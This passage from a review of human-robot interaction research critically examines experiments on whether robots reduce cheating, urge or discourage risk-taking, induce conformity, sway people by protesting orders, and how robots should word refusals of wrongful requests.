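The 50% benchmark is also less reliable than it looks, because every participant got the same fixed sequence of throws. The bottom of the die had the higher number in 12 of the 20 throws, so someone who honestly guessed "bottom" every time would have been right 60% of the time.

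In *Human Dishonesty in the Presence of a Robot*, Petisca, Leite and colleagues (2022) ran a larger version at a Swedish university, with a random die, 48 throws, and a second cinema ticket as the prize. Of the 123 participants, 41 played alone and the rest played next to the robot Pepper, which spoke after the 12th, 24th and 36th throws. It made neutral remarks to half of them, such as "This is a fun game." For the other half, its remarks depended on their score. If they had scored 52 points or more in the previous 12 throws, the first remark was about how often they guessed right, the second was "Do not be a cheater", and the third was that their luck was unusual. If they had scored less, Pepper only said how far along they were.

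Petisca and colleagues set the threshold for an accusation at 52 points because only about 5% of a million simulated honest rounds reached it. Over three rounds, an honest player still had about a 14% chance of being accused at least once.

| Group | Correct guesses, all throws | Correct guesses, last 12 throws | Felt monitored (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 74% | 76% | 3.4 |
| Pepper, neutral remarks | 69% | 72% | 4.2 |
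| Pepper, remarks that depended on the score | 64% | 60% | 4.6 |

All three groups cheated. In the last 12 throws, after participants had heard everything Pepper would say, those whose scores it was tracking cheated significantly less than those who were alone (p = 0.005). Neutral remarks from Pepper made no clear difference. The difference between the two versions of Pepper, which would isolate the effect of responding to the score, was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

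This is better evidence that a robot can reduce cheating than the earlier studies provide. But when Pepper responded to a high score, it both objected and showed that it had noticed something suspicious.

### Moral advice before the decision

The 51 people in the worked calculation were the control group in an experiment on whether a robot can persuade people in advance to be honest. Kim and colleagues recruited 240 Americans on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 199. The participants watched videos of a Nao robot explaining the die game. For three of the four groups, Nao then added a sentence of moral advice. One version appealed to a rule, a second to the kind of person a cheater is, and the third, drawn from Confucian role ethics, to the participant's role as a member of the Mechanical Turk community.

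| Nao's advice | People | Share who reported a five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 35% |
| Cheating "is morally wrong behavior" | 53 | 38% |
| Cheating "will make you a cheater" | 48 | 48% |
| A good community member would not cheat at others' expense | 47 | 43% |

An honest group would report a five about 17% of the time. Every group reported fives more often than that, so people cheated whatever the robot said. The three groups that got advice reported slightly more fives than the control group, but the differences were not significant. Earlier research with human advisers had found that warning people against being "a cheater" worked better than telling them not to cheat.

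However, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. If advice had halved the share of people who lied, from 22% to 11%, the share of fives would have fallen only from 35% to about 26%. With 50 people in each group, chance typically produces differences of about that size. The control group also got a warning of sorts, because Nao told everyone that they shared a limited pool of money with the next participant and that cheating would leave that person with less.

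In a follow-up, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) had either a human or a Nao robot deliver the advice to 663 people. They also recorded each person's actual throw, so they could see who lied. Role-based advice from the human reduced cheating, though the effect was barely significant, while none of the robot's advice had a detectable effect. This suggests that role-based advice can have some effect, but a significant result for one adviser and not for the other doesn't prove that the two differ.

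The largest test is in *Can robot advisers encourage honesty?* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2024). In three studies with 1,693 people, a robot gave advice based on rules, identity or roles, or gave no advice. Kim and colleagues again found no reduction in cheating, even when they introduced the robot as having moral capacity. The large sample makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the research team was largely the same throughout, so the result still needs independent confirmation.

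### Reactance

In the 2024 studies, Kim and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the more moral capacity people attributed to the robot, the more likely they were to cheat.

Kim and colleagues explain this by reactance, which is resistance to a message that seems to threaten one's freedom. The forbidden option can become more attractive because choosing it shows people that they still decide for themselves. A robot that seems to understand right and wrong could provoke more reactance than one that seems to be playing a recording, because its advice sounds more like a judgement. According to the theory of robots as moral agents, seeing a robot this way gives it influence. If Kim and colleagues are right, it can also lead people to do the opposite of what the robot advises.

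But the link is a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned who got advice, but not how much moral capacity each person saw in the robot. People who readily attribute minds to machines may differ in other ways that affect cheating. Careless participants might pick high numbers on every scale and claim a high throw as well. If people rated the robot after playing, those who had cheated might have felt judged and so credited the robot with more moral understanding.

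The people who got no advice had nothing to react against, so if those among them who attributed more moral capacity to the robot also cheated more, reactance would not explain the link. A stronger test would be to lead some people to see more moral capacity in the robot than others do, and measure whether they feel pressured and annoyed. Introducing the robot as morally capable was a step in this direction, but it didn't make the advice work.

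### When the robot is the one people lie to

In most of these experiments the robot was an onlooker or an adviser, and any loss from a lie fell on the researchers' budget or another participant. In *Can Robots Trust Us?*, Diana, Hortensius and Kret (2025) instead made the robot a partner in a coin-toss game that tempts people to cheat. Participants played with a humanoid avatar on a screen, a machine-like robot, and a person who pretended to be another participant. The researchers also varied the size of each partner's pupils, using contact lenses for the human, because earlier work suggested that people are more honest with partners with large pupils.

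In preliminary results, 200 Europeans were more honest with the human than with the avatar or the robot. Large pupils seemed to widen this gap, and small ones to narrow it. Seventy-five Japanese participants seemed about equally dishonest with all three, apart from a slight difference between the avatar and the human when pupils were small. Diana and colleagues give no effect sizes, so it is too early to say how big the cultural difference is. But the European result is a reason not to assume, from Hoffman's similar figures for the robot and the experimenter, that people are as honest with robots as with humans.

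A robot's gaze can affect how honestly people treat it. In *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction*, Schellen, Bossi and Wykowska (2021) analysed data from 30 people who told an on-screen robot, iCub, whether it had remembered a sequence of colours correctly. A truthful answer earned 5 cents. A lie earned 15 cents, except that a random third of lies were "caught" and lost the participant 15 cents, so lying and telling the truth paid the same on average. After each answer, iCub either looked up at the participant or looked away. People were more likely to tell the truth on the next turn if iCub had looked up at them after a lie, but looking up after a truthful answer made no difference.

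iCub looked up after two-thirds of lies but only a third of truthful answers. Participants might have sensed this pattern and concluded that the robot noticed when they lied, although Schellen and colleagues emphasise that its gaze did not show whether a person had been caught.

### Watching and advising

Together, the experiments suggest that a robot that watches people can sometimes reduce cheating, while a robot that gives moral advice in advance does not. One plausible reason is that the watching robot is present at each decision, whereas the advice comes once, before the temptation, and is easy to forget or dismiss.

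Physical presence could explain the difference equally well. Hoffman's robot and Petisca's Pepper were in the room, while Nao gave its advice on video in the 2021 experiments. Petisca also had people play the die game at home, and those who had a video of EMYS staring at them cheated as much as those who didn't. In *"No Chit Chat!" A Warning From a Physical Versus Virtual Robot Invigilator* (Ahmad and Refik, 2022), a Nao robot supervised pairs of people taking a programming test and told them off for talking or peeking. People talked more in front of a virtual Nao than a physical one.

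The content of the message probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Pepper told people with suspiciously high scores, "Do not be a cheater", which is almost the same as the appeal about identity that failed on video. But Pepper said it in person, in response to apparent cheating that had just happened, and as one of several remarks, so any of these could have made the difference. Researchers could separate them by having a robot give the same warning before or after apparent cheating, in the room or on a screen.

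### Conscience or fear of getting caught

A robot that makes people cheat less has moral influence in the broad sense, because it has changed their conduct. A security camera can have the same influence, but it doesn't work by changing people's view of theft. For the debate about norms, it matters whether the robot made honesty seem more important or only made cheating seem riskier.

Hoffman's robot couldn't see the screen, which is evidence against the idea that people reasoned it might catch them, though people can feel watched without working out what the watcher sees. The silent EMYS could see the screen from where it sat. Petisca and colleagues lean towards the view that Pepper's remarks made people face their cheating, which threatened their image of themselves as honest. They point out that people did not feel significantly more monitored by the Pepper that tracked their scores than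 by the one that made neutral remarks.

Their own data still make fear a plausible explanation, however. Only the Pepper that tracked scores made people feel significantly more monitored than being alone did. When participants described what the robot could do, 31% of the abilities they listed for that version involved monitoring, compared with 13% for the other. Some may have worried that it would tell the researchers, who were about to hand out the tickets.

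None of these studies measured whether people found cheating less acceptable afterwards, so they provide no evidence that a norm became stronger. Researchers could measure this, and also let people play again after the robot has left. If people went straight back to cheating, the robot had probably only deterred them.

### Did the talking robot's silence license cheating?

Although people cheated with the instructing EMYS, the experiment doesn't suggest that they took its failure to object as permission. Permission should make people cheat more than they would alone, but they reported correct guesses 58% of the time with the instructing robot and 59% without any robot. In the Swedish study, people who heard Pepper make neutral remarks also cheated no more than people who were alone. At most, the robots that said nothing about cheating failed to deter it.

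The silence was also hard to interpret as approval. People made their guesses in their heads, so EMYS could not know that anyone had lied, and a listener can't condone a lie it hasn't noticed. Petisca and colleagues suggest that the scripted speech made the robot's limits obvious. People who noticed them would have had no reason to read anything into what it didn't say. The robot did read out the final score without comment, which comes closer to acceptance, but by then the game was over. The two versions of EMYS also sat in different places, so speech was not the only difference between them.

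The figures don't rule out a licensing effect either. A robot's presence might have discouraged cheating while its failure to object encouraged it, leaving about as much cheating as when people played alone. To test this, researchers would need to use a robot that clearly notices the cheating and says nothing, then ask people what they thought its silence meant.

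## Experiments on urging, group pressure and protest

None of the robots in the honesty experiments encouraged anybody to cheat. In other experiments, robots have urged players to take risks, joined together to contradict people, and begged people to take back an order. Little of this research involves wrongdoing, but it shows when people give in to a robot.

### Urging people to take risks

In *The robot made me do it* (published online in 2020), Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues tested whether a robot could talk people into taking more risks with money. They had 180 psychology students, 154 of them women, play a game in which they inflated 30 balloons on a screen. Each pump added a penny to the winnings for that balloon. Players could cash in at any time and move on to the next balloon, but if the balloon burst first, they lost its winnings.

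A third of the students played alone. Another third played next to the robot Pepper, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. The rest played next to Pepper too, but it also made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" whenever a balloon burst or a player cashed in before 50 pumps. The researchers lost one person's data because of faulty equipment, which left 179 participants.

| Measure | Urged by Pepper, compared with playing alone | Urged by Pepper, compared with a silent Pepper |
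|---|---|---|
| Pumps (median) | 23% more | 22% more |
| Bursts (median) | 38% more | 38% more |
| Winnings (average) | 20% more | 16% more |

The silent Pepper made almost no difference, although earlier research had found that people take more risks when other people are merely present. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that the students didn't think a silent robot was judging them.

The effect of urging is less certain than the paper's main statistics suggest. The analysis of pumps in effect treats each pump as separate evidence, although one bold player can make more than a thousand. The comparison of winnings is a better guide because it counts each player once. Its p-values were 0.02 against playing alone and 0.03 against the silent Pepper, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

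Pepper was also giving good advice. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th, so a player who planned to stop after *n* pumps could expect to win, in pence:

n × (128 − n) / 128

On average, 30 pumps earn 23 pence, 50 earn 30.5 pence, and 64 earn the maximum of 32 pence. Pepper urged on players who stopped before 50 pumps, which was too cautious. The experiment therefore shows a robot talking people out of excessive caution, but not into something reckless. The players may have kept pumping to keep Pepper quiet rather than because they found it persuasive.

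### Urging people to hold back

Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025), in *Robots to the rescue*, repeated the game with 172 students and added a version of Pepper that discouraged risk with remarks such as "I think you are risking too much." Sixty-one students played with the discouraging Pepper, 60 with an encouraging one and 51 alone. Students received their winnings as raffle tickets for shopping vouchers instead of cash.

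Students with the discouraging Pepper pumped about 37% less than those who played alone (95% confidence interval 27% to 47% less) and won about 36% less. By the arithmetic above, Pepper was now giving most players bad advice, and following it reduced their winnings.

The encouraging Pepper had no detectable effect. Students who heard its encouragement pumped about 4% less than those who were alone, with a confidence interval from 14% less to 8% more. Because the interval excludes an increase of around 20%, the second experiment conflicts with the first, and a shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference.

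Gummerum and colleagues report that the students who played alone rated themselves as more willing to take risks, averaging 4.07 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 3.52 in both robot groups. They conclude that chance had put bolder students in the control group, which could have hidden an effect of encouragement. But by their estimate, an extra point on this scale went with only about 5% more pumps, so the imbalance would explain a difference of about 3% in pumps. The students rated themselves after the game, so the ratings may partly reflect what happened during it. In the first experiment, too, the students who had played alone gave themselves the highest ratings.

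In the first experiment, players who were alone became more cautious after a burst, while those whom Pepper urged on did not. This also suggested that encouragement might work by keeping people from becoming more cautious. But in the second experiment, players who were alone didn't become more cautious after a burst either, so this explanation is in doubt as well.

Together, the two experiments support the claim that a robot's remarks during a task can change how much risk people take. They don't settle whether a robot's encouragement can make people take more risks. Gummerum and colleagues cite an experiment with on-screen human and robot characters that had the same pattern as theirs, in which discouragement reduced risk-taking but encouragement did not increase it. They also cite one in which encouragement did increase risk-taking, and more so when people and the robot touched.

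Pepper's discouragement had an effect even though robots' moral advice failed to reduce cheating, perhaps because Pepper was in the room and kept commenting as people played. Students with a better impression of the discouraging Pepper also pumped less, as one would expect if the robot had referent power, which comes from being liked. But the evidence is borderline (p = 0.045), and the students rated Pepper only after playing.

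### Outnumbered by robots

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often give an obviously wrong answer to a simple question if everyone else in the group has given it. Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated his experiment with robots in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018). According to Gizmodo, 60 adults judged which lines on a screen were the same length, either alone, with three other people, or with three Nao robots. In two-thirds of the rounds, the other people or the robots all gave the same wrong answer.

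The adults often went along with the other people but not with the robots. Vollmer and colleagues then had 43 children aged seven to nine do the task, either alone or with the robots, and the children followed the robots. No children did the task with human peers, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed other children more.

An adult experimenter was in the room with the children, who may have felt that the robots spoke for the adults. Vollmer and colleagues reply that this would still be pressure from robots, because robots usually belong to someone and may pass on their owners' influence. Their reply is reasonable if the question is how robots would affect children in a school that buys them. The objection matters more for theories of why robots have influence, because the children may have been deferring to the people behind the robots rather than to the robots.

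Adults sometimes follow robots. In *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018), people who played a game with a group of robots had a conformity rate of 29%, compared with 6% in a control group. At first, they conformed about as often as Asch's participants had. Many stopped after the robots chose an incorrect answer, because they no longer trusted the robots.

People can conform because they think the group is right (informational conformity) or because they feel pressure to fit in (normative conformity). Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, tried to separate the two in a game without objectively correct answers, which 63 people played with three robots. They concluded that robots can cause both.

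For moral influence, the distinction is important, because informational conformity changes a person's judgement, while normative conformity may change only their conduct.

However, these experiments tested judgements about line lengths and ambiguous games, not about right and wrong, so it is unclear whether people would conform more or less on a moral question. They might conform more because moral questions are often less clear-cut than the length of a line, and ambiguity tends to make people rely more on others. Moral questions also seldom have an answer that somebody can reveal, so robots could keep giving bad moral advice without losing people's trust, as the robots in Salomons's game eventually did. But people might conform less if they think robots are better at measuring things than at judging what is right.

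One small experiment came closer to moral subjects. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) showed 17 people sets of images that represented human values and asked which of two words suited each set better. Two Furhat robots then gave their own answers, and people could change theirs. Between rounds, the robots described other pictures. One robot, which the researchers call "value-aware", connected the pictures to human experience, for example by saying how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you. The other commented on things like the colours.

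People switched their answers 15 out of 66 times (22.7%) when both robots disagreed with them, 3 out of 106 times when only the value-aware robot disagreed, and once out of 98 times when only the other robot did. The comparison between the robots depends on just four changed answers, so it can't show whether value awareness makes a robot more influential. A few easily swayed people could also account for most of the 15 switches. The experiment can show that some people will change an ambiguous answer when two robots disagree with them, but the sample is too small to show how common this is. Choosing a word for a picture of a parent and child is also not a moral decision, even if the picture is about a moral value.

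### A robot that begs

Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, tested whether people would drop an order if a robot protested against it. Participants believed they were testing how well a Nao robot understood speech. They had to tell it to knock down at least one of three towers of aluminium cans, and the experimenter told them that more would be better.

The yellow and blue towers were already standing when participants arrived. The robot finished the red one in front of them, acted proud of it, and later said, "Please be careful around my tower." It knocked down the yellow and blue towers as soon as participants told it to. When a participant first ordered it to knock down the red one, it replied, "But I just built the red tower." If the participant insisted, it said it had worked really hard on it. The third time, it said "Please, no," knelt down and sobbed.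 The fourth time, it shuffled over with its head down and knocked down the tower.

About half of the people who faced these protests left the red tower standing, while nobody did when the robot obeyed without protesting. The protests therefore changed what people did, although they gave up little by sparing the red tower, because one of the others was enough to complete the task.

*When Robots Object*, a follow-up by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, examined whether the robot's voice was responsible. Half of the 42 students heard the protests, and the other half read them on a laptop, with a sad emoticon in place of the sobbing.

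| Protest | Had the red tower knocked down | Left it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 13 | 8 |
| Written | 10 | 11 |

The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.536). Briggs and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a further analysis that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, even though in their own figures more people spared the tower after written protests. Everyone in the follow-up met a protesting robot, so the evidence that protest works comes from the earlier comparison. The researchers also switched between speech and text from one day to the next instead of assigning people at random.

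People gave different reasons for sparing the tower. Of the six who gave a reason after a spoken protest, four mentioned the robot's emotional display and two mentioned its reluctance. After a written protest, ten of eleven mentioned its reluctance. So pity can't be the whole explanation. Some people may have thought the robot had a fair complaint, while others may have found it awkward to keep insisting, or wondered whether the researchers wanted them to stop.

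According to Briggs and colleagues, earlier experiments found much the same effect when the protesting robot hadn't built the tower itself, and when it looked less like a person. People may therefore be responding mostly to the objection and the reason for it. Researchers have separately tested whether some wordings of a refusal work better than others.

The protest also bears on whether not refusing signals endorsement. The robot complies by the fourth order, which is the clearest way of not refusing, but anyone who had watched it sob over its cans would struggle to believe that it approved. A robot can evidently obey an order without seeming to endorse it, as long as it has objected first.

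### Being in the room

In another experiment, people moved books for a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. At one point the robot asked them to throw books away, a request similar to the order to bin the colleague's notebook. They were more likely to do so when the robot was in the room. They greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily in both cases, so its presence seems to have mattered most for the request they had some reason to question.

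*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive when they shared a room with people than when they appeared on a screen. The survey examined the direction of the effects, not their average size. Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos (2022) reviewed 60 studies in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* and found that robots were generally more persuasive than leaflets, phones and other media, but results were mixed when researchers compared them with on-screen characters or with people.

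The studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed also have serious limits as evidence. More than half had fewer than 20 participants, and 87% took place in a laboratory. Only two of the field studies followed people over a long period, one for six weeks and the other for six months.

If a robot's presence makes people more compliant, experiments that use videos or written dialogues may underestimate how much a robot can change what people do. They don't necessarily underestimate its effect on moral judgement, because the people who threw books away may have thought that nobody wanted the books or that the researchers would retrieve them later.

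### How people treat agents and humans

Most of these experiments had no human in the robot's place, so they can't show whether a person would have had more influence. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people interacted one-to-one with either a human or an artificial agent in the same role, such as a robot, chatbot or on-screen character. Their meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining results, used 468 effect sizes from 146 studies. They sorted these into 23 kinds of response and analysed each kind separately.

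| Response | Average difference (agent minus human) | Number of studies | Heterogeneity (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | 9 | 22% |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | 8 | 0% |
| Social alignment | 0.00 | 22 | 33% |
| Agency attributed to the partner | −0.71 | 11 | 95% |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | +0.09 | 19 | 95% |

The differences are in standard deviations, much like Cohen's d. Prosocial behaviour means helping or benefiting the other party, for example by sharing money in a game. Moral engagement covers moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt. People showed less of both with agents than with humans. If one person who dealt with a human and one who dealt with an agent were picked at random, the first would behave more prosocially about 68% of the time.

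Social alignment means adapting to a partner, for instance by taking their advice or matching their movements. In the review, people on average did this as much with agents as with humans, and the data favoured "no difference" by about 19 to 1. The review left out children. It also left out groups, so it does not conflict with Vollmer's finding that adults followed groups of people but not groups of robots.

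Heterogeneity is the extent to which the true effect differs from study to study. I² estimates the share of variation between results that comes from these differences rather than chance. When it is high, the average can be a poor guide to any particular case. For example, the average difference in satisfaction is close to zero, but people were noticeably more satisfied with agents than with humans as opponents, and about equally satisfied with both when cooperating. Similarly, the gap in attributed agency was 1.25 standard deviations face to face but only 0.37 through a computer, where the true gap could easily have been zero.

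The low figures for prosocial behaviour and moral engagement mean the studies largely agree, so these averages are more trustworthy. But with only eight or nine studies for each, real variation could go unnoticed. Agreement between studies is also weak evidence about situations that none of them covered. Most involved a single meeting in a laboratory or online, and none used agents based on generative AI.

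The review also found that people held agents much less responsible than humans in studies that asked them to imagine an interaction, but that the gap was small and not significant in the three studies with real-time interaction. What people say about a robot in a written story may therefore differ from how they respond to one in front of them.

### Moral influence or social influence?

An experiment is evidence about morality only if it involves something that people might think is wrong. The balloon games don't, because players risked only their own winnings. They would if each burst balloon also cost another player money. Hanoch and colleagues describe robots' effect on ethical risk-taking as an open question. The experiments with lines, games and picture labels are about agreeing with others on matters of fact or taste. All of these results show general social influence, which makes it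 more plausible that a robot could sway a moral decision, but none shows a robot doing so.

The experiments with the tower and the books bear more directly on morality. It is usually wrong to destroy something someone worked hard on or to throw away other people's books. But whether these norms apply here depends on what people believed: that the robot could be wronged, or that the books mattered to anyone. If people did believe this, the robot's protest led some of them to act better, and its request led some to act worse. Neither result shows that anyone's view of right and wrong had changed.

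The differences in prosocial behaviour and moral engagement that Zhou and colleagues found concern how well people treat an agent, not whether the agent changes their morals. Someone who would share less money with a robot than with a person might still follow the robot's advice on whether to hand in a lost wallet.

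## Experiments on how a robot should refuse

When a Nao robot pleaded not to have to knock down its tower of cans, about half of the people who faced its protests left the tower standing. The robot would have knocked it down if they had insisted. Other researchers have studied robots that object to a request and don't give in, and have compared ways of wording the objection.

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, argue that a robot should accept an order only if five conditions hold:

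1. It knows how to do what the person asked.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Its role obliges it to obey this person.
5. Doing it would not violate a norm.

Few people mind when a robot refuses a request because it can't carry it out. To show why a robot should consider more than whether it is able to comply, Briggs and colleagues imagine a contractor asking a robot for one more plank for the floor and the robot tearing a board off the neighbour's fence.

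They also see a refusal as the start of a discussion. In one demonstration, a person told a Nao standing on a desk to walk forward, and it refused because there was nothing ahead to support it. The person promised to catch it, and it walked. Moral refusals leave less room for discussion. The promise to catch the robot removed the danger, but an employee who wants a robot to throw away a colleague's notebook can seldom offer anything that would make doing so acceptable.

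A robot could avoid the awkwardness of refusing by agreeing and then doing nothing. Briggs and colleagues advise against this because it deceives the person who asked. It would also leave anyone who overheard thinking that the robot was willing.

### Too polite or too harsh

Refusing is awkward because it threatens the other person's face, or public self-image. Politeness theory distinguishes positive face, the wish for approval, from negative face, the wish to be free from imposition. An order threatens the recipient's negative face, while a moral refusal mainly threatens the positive face of the person who gave the order, because it expresses disapproval of what they wanted.

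Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, proposed that the face threat of a robot's refusal should be proportional to the severity of the violation. They expected people to dislike a robot that was too harsh. They also suspected that a robot that was too polite about a serious wrong might seem to approve of it, even while refusing.

To test this, they showed 58 Americans on Mechanical Turk videos of Pepper teaching two students the board game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other then asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper gives either a mild reply, asking whether the student is sure about making such a request, or a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw both requests with both replies, and rated Pepper's harshness from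 0 (not harsh enough) to 100 (too harsh), with 50 as the ideal.

| Request | Reply | Verdict on its harshness | Bayes factor for that verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Mild question | About right | 1.4 |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh | 88,850 |
| Wallet | Mild question | Not harsh enough | 2.7 |
| Wallet | Rebuke | About right | 3.0 |

All four results fit the hypothesis, but the evidence is strong for only one, participants' view that Pepper shouldn't tell somebody off for wanting a hint. The result that bears on tacit endorsement is that the mild question was too soft a response to the wallet request, and the evidence for it would only move a reader from even odds to a probability of about 73%. Participants also rated only how harsh Pepper was, and weren't asked whether it seemed to approve.

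People also liked Pepper less after it rebuked the student who wanted a hint, while the other combinations made no clear difference. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot unsure how to word a refusal should err on the mild side. This is good advice for a robot that needs people to like it, but perhaps not for one that is supposed to uphold a norm.

### Four ways to object

Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, tested a wider range of wordings with 31 people from an engineering university. The participants sat down with a Furhat robot and played the part of Riley, who is building a circuit with a teammate called Sam. The robot keeps the time and the score, and gives out the codes that the two need to collect their pay. When Sam goes to the toilet, Riley asks the robot for one of four things:

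- to hand over Sam's payment code
- to take five minutes off the team's recorded time
- to agree that Sam is unqualified for the task
- to pretend not to recognise Sam when he comes back, as a prank

The robot's four replies came from politeness theory, which distinguishes four strategies for doing something that threatens face.

| Reply | Name in politeness theory | What the robot said |
|---|---|---|
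| Blunt | Bald on record | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." |
| Formal | Negative politeness | Apologised, then reminded Riley that "on this team, we don't ask such things" |
| Familiar | Positive politeness | Called Riley "friend" and asked, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?" |
| Vague | Off-record | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." |

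Each participant made every request and heard every reply to each one, 16 exchanges in all. The same three researchers and a new colleague later repeated the experiment online with 200 people. *We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this replication, in which participants watched videos of Riley and the robot. Each person saw four exchanges, which together covered every request and every reply once.

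In both experiments, people rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate each reply was and how likely it was to be effective in dealing with the request:

| Reply | Effective, in person | Effective, online | Appropriate, in person | Appropriate, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.11 | 5.76 |
| Formal | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.85 | 6.14 |
| Familiar | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
| Vague | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.62 | 5.14 |

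People rated the blunt and formal replies, which Mott and colleagues class as direct, as more appropriate and more effective than the familiar and vague ones. Online, the formal reply scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the vague one on both ratings, a fairly large gap. But people still rated the vague reply as appropriate on the whole, and they rated its effectiveness almost exactly at the middle of the scale.

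Politeness theory ranks the four strategies from harshest to softest as blunt, familiar, formal and vague. Participants instead found the formal reply the most polite, and the vague one about as harsh as the familiar one. Mott and colleagues suggest that the vague reply sounded passive-aggressive because the robot couldn't manage the light tone that such a remark needs.

Participants rated the blunt reply harsher in person than online, with averages of 4.95 and 3.83 on a scale from 1 (extremely polite) to 7 (extremely harsh). One likely reason is that people in the laboratory had just made the request themselves and were being told off, while the online participants watched the robot tell off Riley. This is only a guess, because the two groups also differed in age and background, but it is a reason for designers to be careful with refusals they have tested only on spectators.

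### Bounded proportionality

Mott and colleagues concluded from the 2024 results that robots should follow what they call bounded proportionality. A robot should match its harshness to the severity of the violation, but choose only among direct replies. It should be blunt about violations with material consequences, such as handing over a payment code, and formal about social ones, such as insulting a teammate. It should avoid hints, teasing and chumminess, which the researchers would leave to people.

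The in-person experiment gave this some support. When Riley wanted the robot to call Sam unqualified, people found the formal reply more appropriate than the blunt one, with a Bayes factor of about 27. But when Riley wanted Sam's payment code, the data favoured no difference between the two replies, with a Bayes factor of nearly 4.

The replication supports only half of the idea. People again preferred direct replies, but the data favoured, by about eight to one, the most effective reply being the same whatever the violation. The data were inconclusive on whether the most appropriate reply depended on the violation. Mott and colleagues read this as showing that the preference for bounded proportionality holds whatever the violation. The results do show that the preference for direct replies is general, but if the same reply is best for a prank and a payment code, there is no need to match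 the reply to the violation. Online participants found the formal reply slightly more appropriate than the blunt one, and the data favoured no difference in effectiveness by about nine to one. On these figures, a robot that always used the formal reply would do as well as one that switched between the two.

Another result makes proportionality harder to interpret. Participants also rated whether each reply was too polite or too harsh for the request, with 4 as a perfect match. Online, the blunt reply came closest at 3.75. The formal reply averaged 2.90, so people found it too polite, yet they rated it the most appropriate. Perhaps they felt that the request deserved a rebuke, but not from a robot. Mott and colleagues similarly suggest that robots may lack the social standing to rebuke people.

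They also point out that all four violations were only requests. The harshness of the robot's reply might have mattered more if it had witnessed something much worse, such as hate speech or a slap, or something trivial, such as a loud sneeze. People also consider factors other than severity. One online participant thought a harsh reply would be justified if Riley had a history of such requests, and a politer one if this was the first.

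### A reply that could mean yes or no

Of the four replies, the vague one is the most relevant to whether failing to refuse signals approval. In politeness theory, going off-record is the closest a speaker can get to not responding at all. The robot said it was surprised but didn't say whether it would do what Riley asked. One online participant complained that it "didn't even give a yes or no" and wondered how the teammate was supposed to know which it meant. Another wanted to know whether the robot would hold out if people kept pushing, or would "switch or submit".

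These comments show that a remark of this kind can leave people unsure what the robot will do, but not that anyone thought the robot approved. People rarely say "What a thing to say" about a request they are happy with, and a listener could easily take it as disapproval from a robot that might still give in. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the robot approved or would comply. Only five of the 200 participants mentioned the robot's wording, though the final open question was about context and didn't invite such comments.

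The comparison between direct and indirect replies is also hard to interpret. The robot refuses outright in the blunt reply and makes it fairly clear in the formal one that the answer is no, but it never declines the request in the familiar or vague replies. People may therefore have rated the indirect replies lower because they dislike hints and chumminess from a robot, or because they wanted it to refuse and it didn't. A reply such as "Not a chance, my friend" would help to separate these explanations, because it is both familiar and a clear refusal.

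### Moral reasons and capacity excuses

A robot that refuses clearly must still decide what reason to give, which is difficult when an act is both wrong and beyond its abilities. If it checks the five conditions in order and reports the first one that fails, it will always say that it is unable to do the act, because ability comes before permissibility on the list.

Hanson and colleagues describe the possible drawbacks of each option. A robot that gives only a moral reason for refusing may lead people to think it can do the act. If it says only that it can't do the act, it may seem willing to do it if it could. Giving both reasons takes longer, and mentioning the inability may make the moral reason seem less important.

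Hanson and colleagues showed 97 Americans videos of a Nao robot standing between two people, one of whom was asleep. The other told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants knew beforehand that pushing would be somewhat hard for the robot and throwing nearly impossible. They each saw three of the nine possible requests, watched four different refusals of each, and chose the refusal they preferred.

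| Reason the robot gave | Times chosen | Share of 291 choices |
|---|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| It would be wrong, and the robot might fail | 126 | 43% |
| The robot might fail | 13 | 4% |
| None ("I cannot do that") | 20 | 7% |

People chose a refusal that included a moral reason nearly nine times out of ten. They chose the capacity excuse alone less often than a refusal with no reason (13 times versus 20), but the difference is too small to mean much.

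Neither the severity of the wrong nor the difficulty of the act made any clear difference. With hot coffee, 48 of 97 choices were for the moral reason alone, compared with 42 of 97 with an empty cup. Even when the robot said its chance of failure was 100%, only five people chose the capacity excuse. The Bayes factors favour "no effect" by more than 7,000 to 1. That figure overstates the evidence, because the analysis treated the 291 choices as independent when each person had made three, but the counts themselves are very even.

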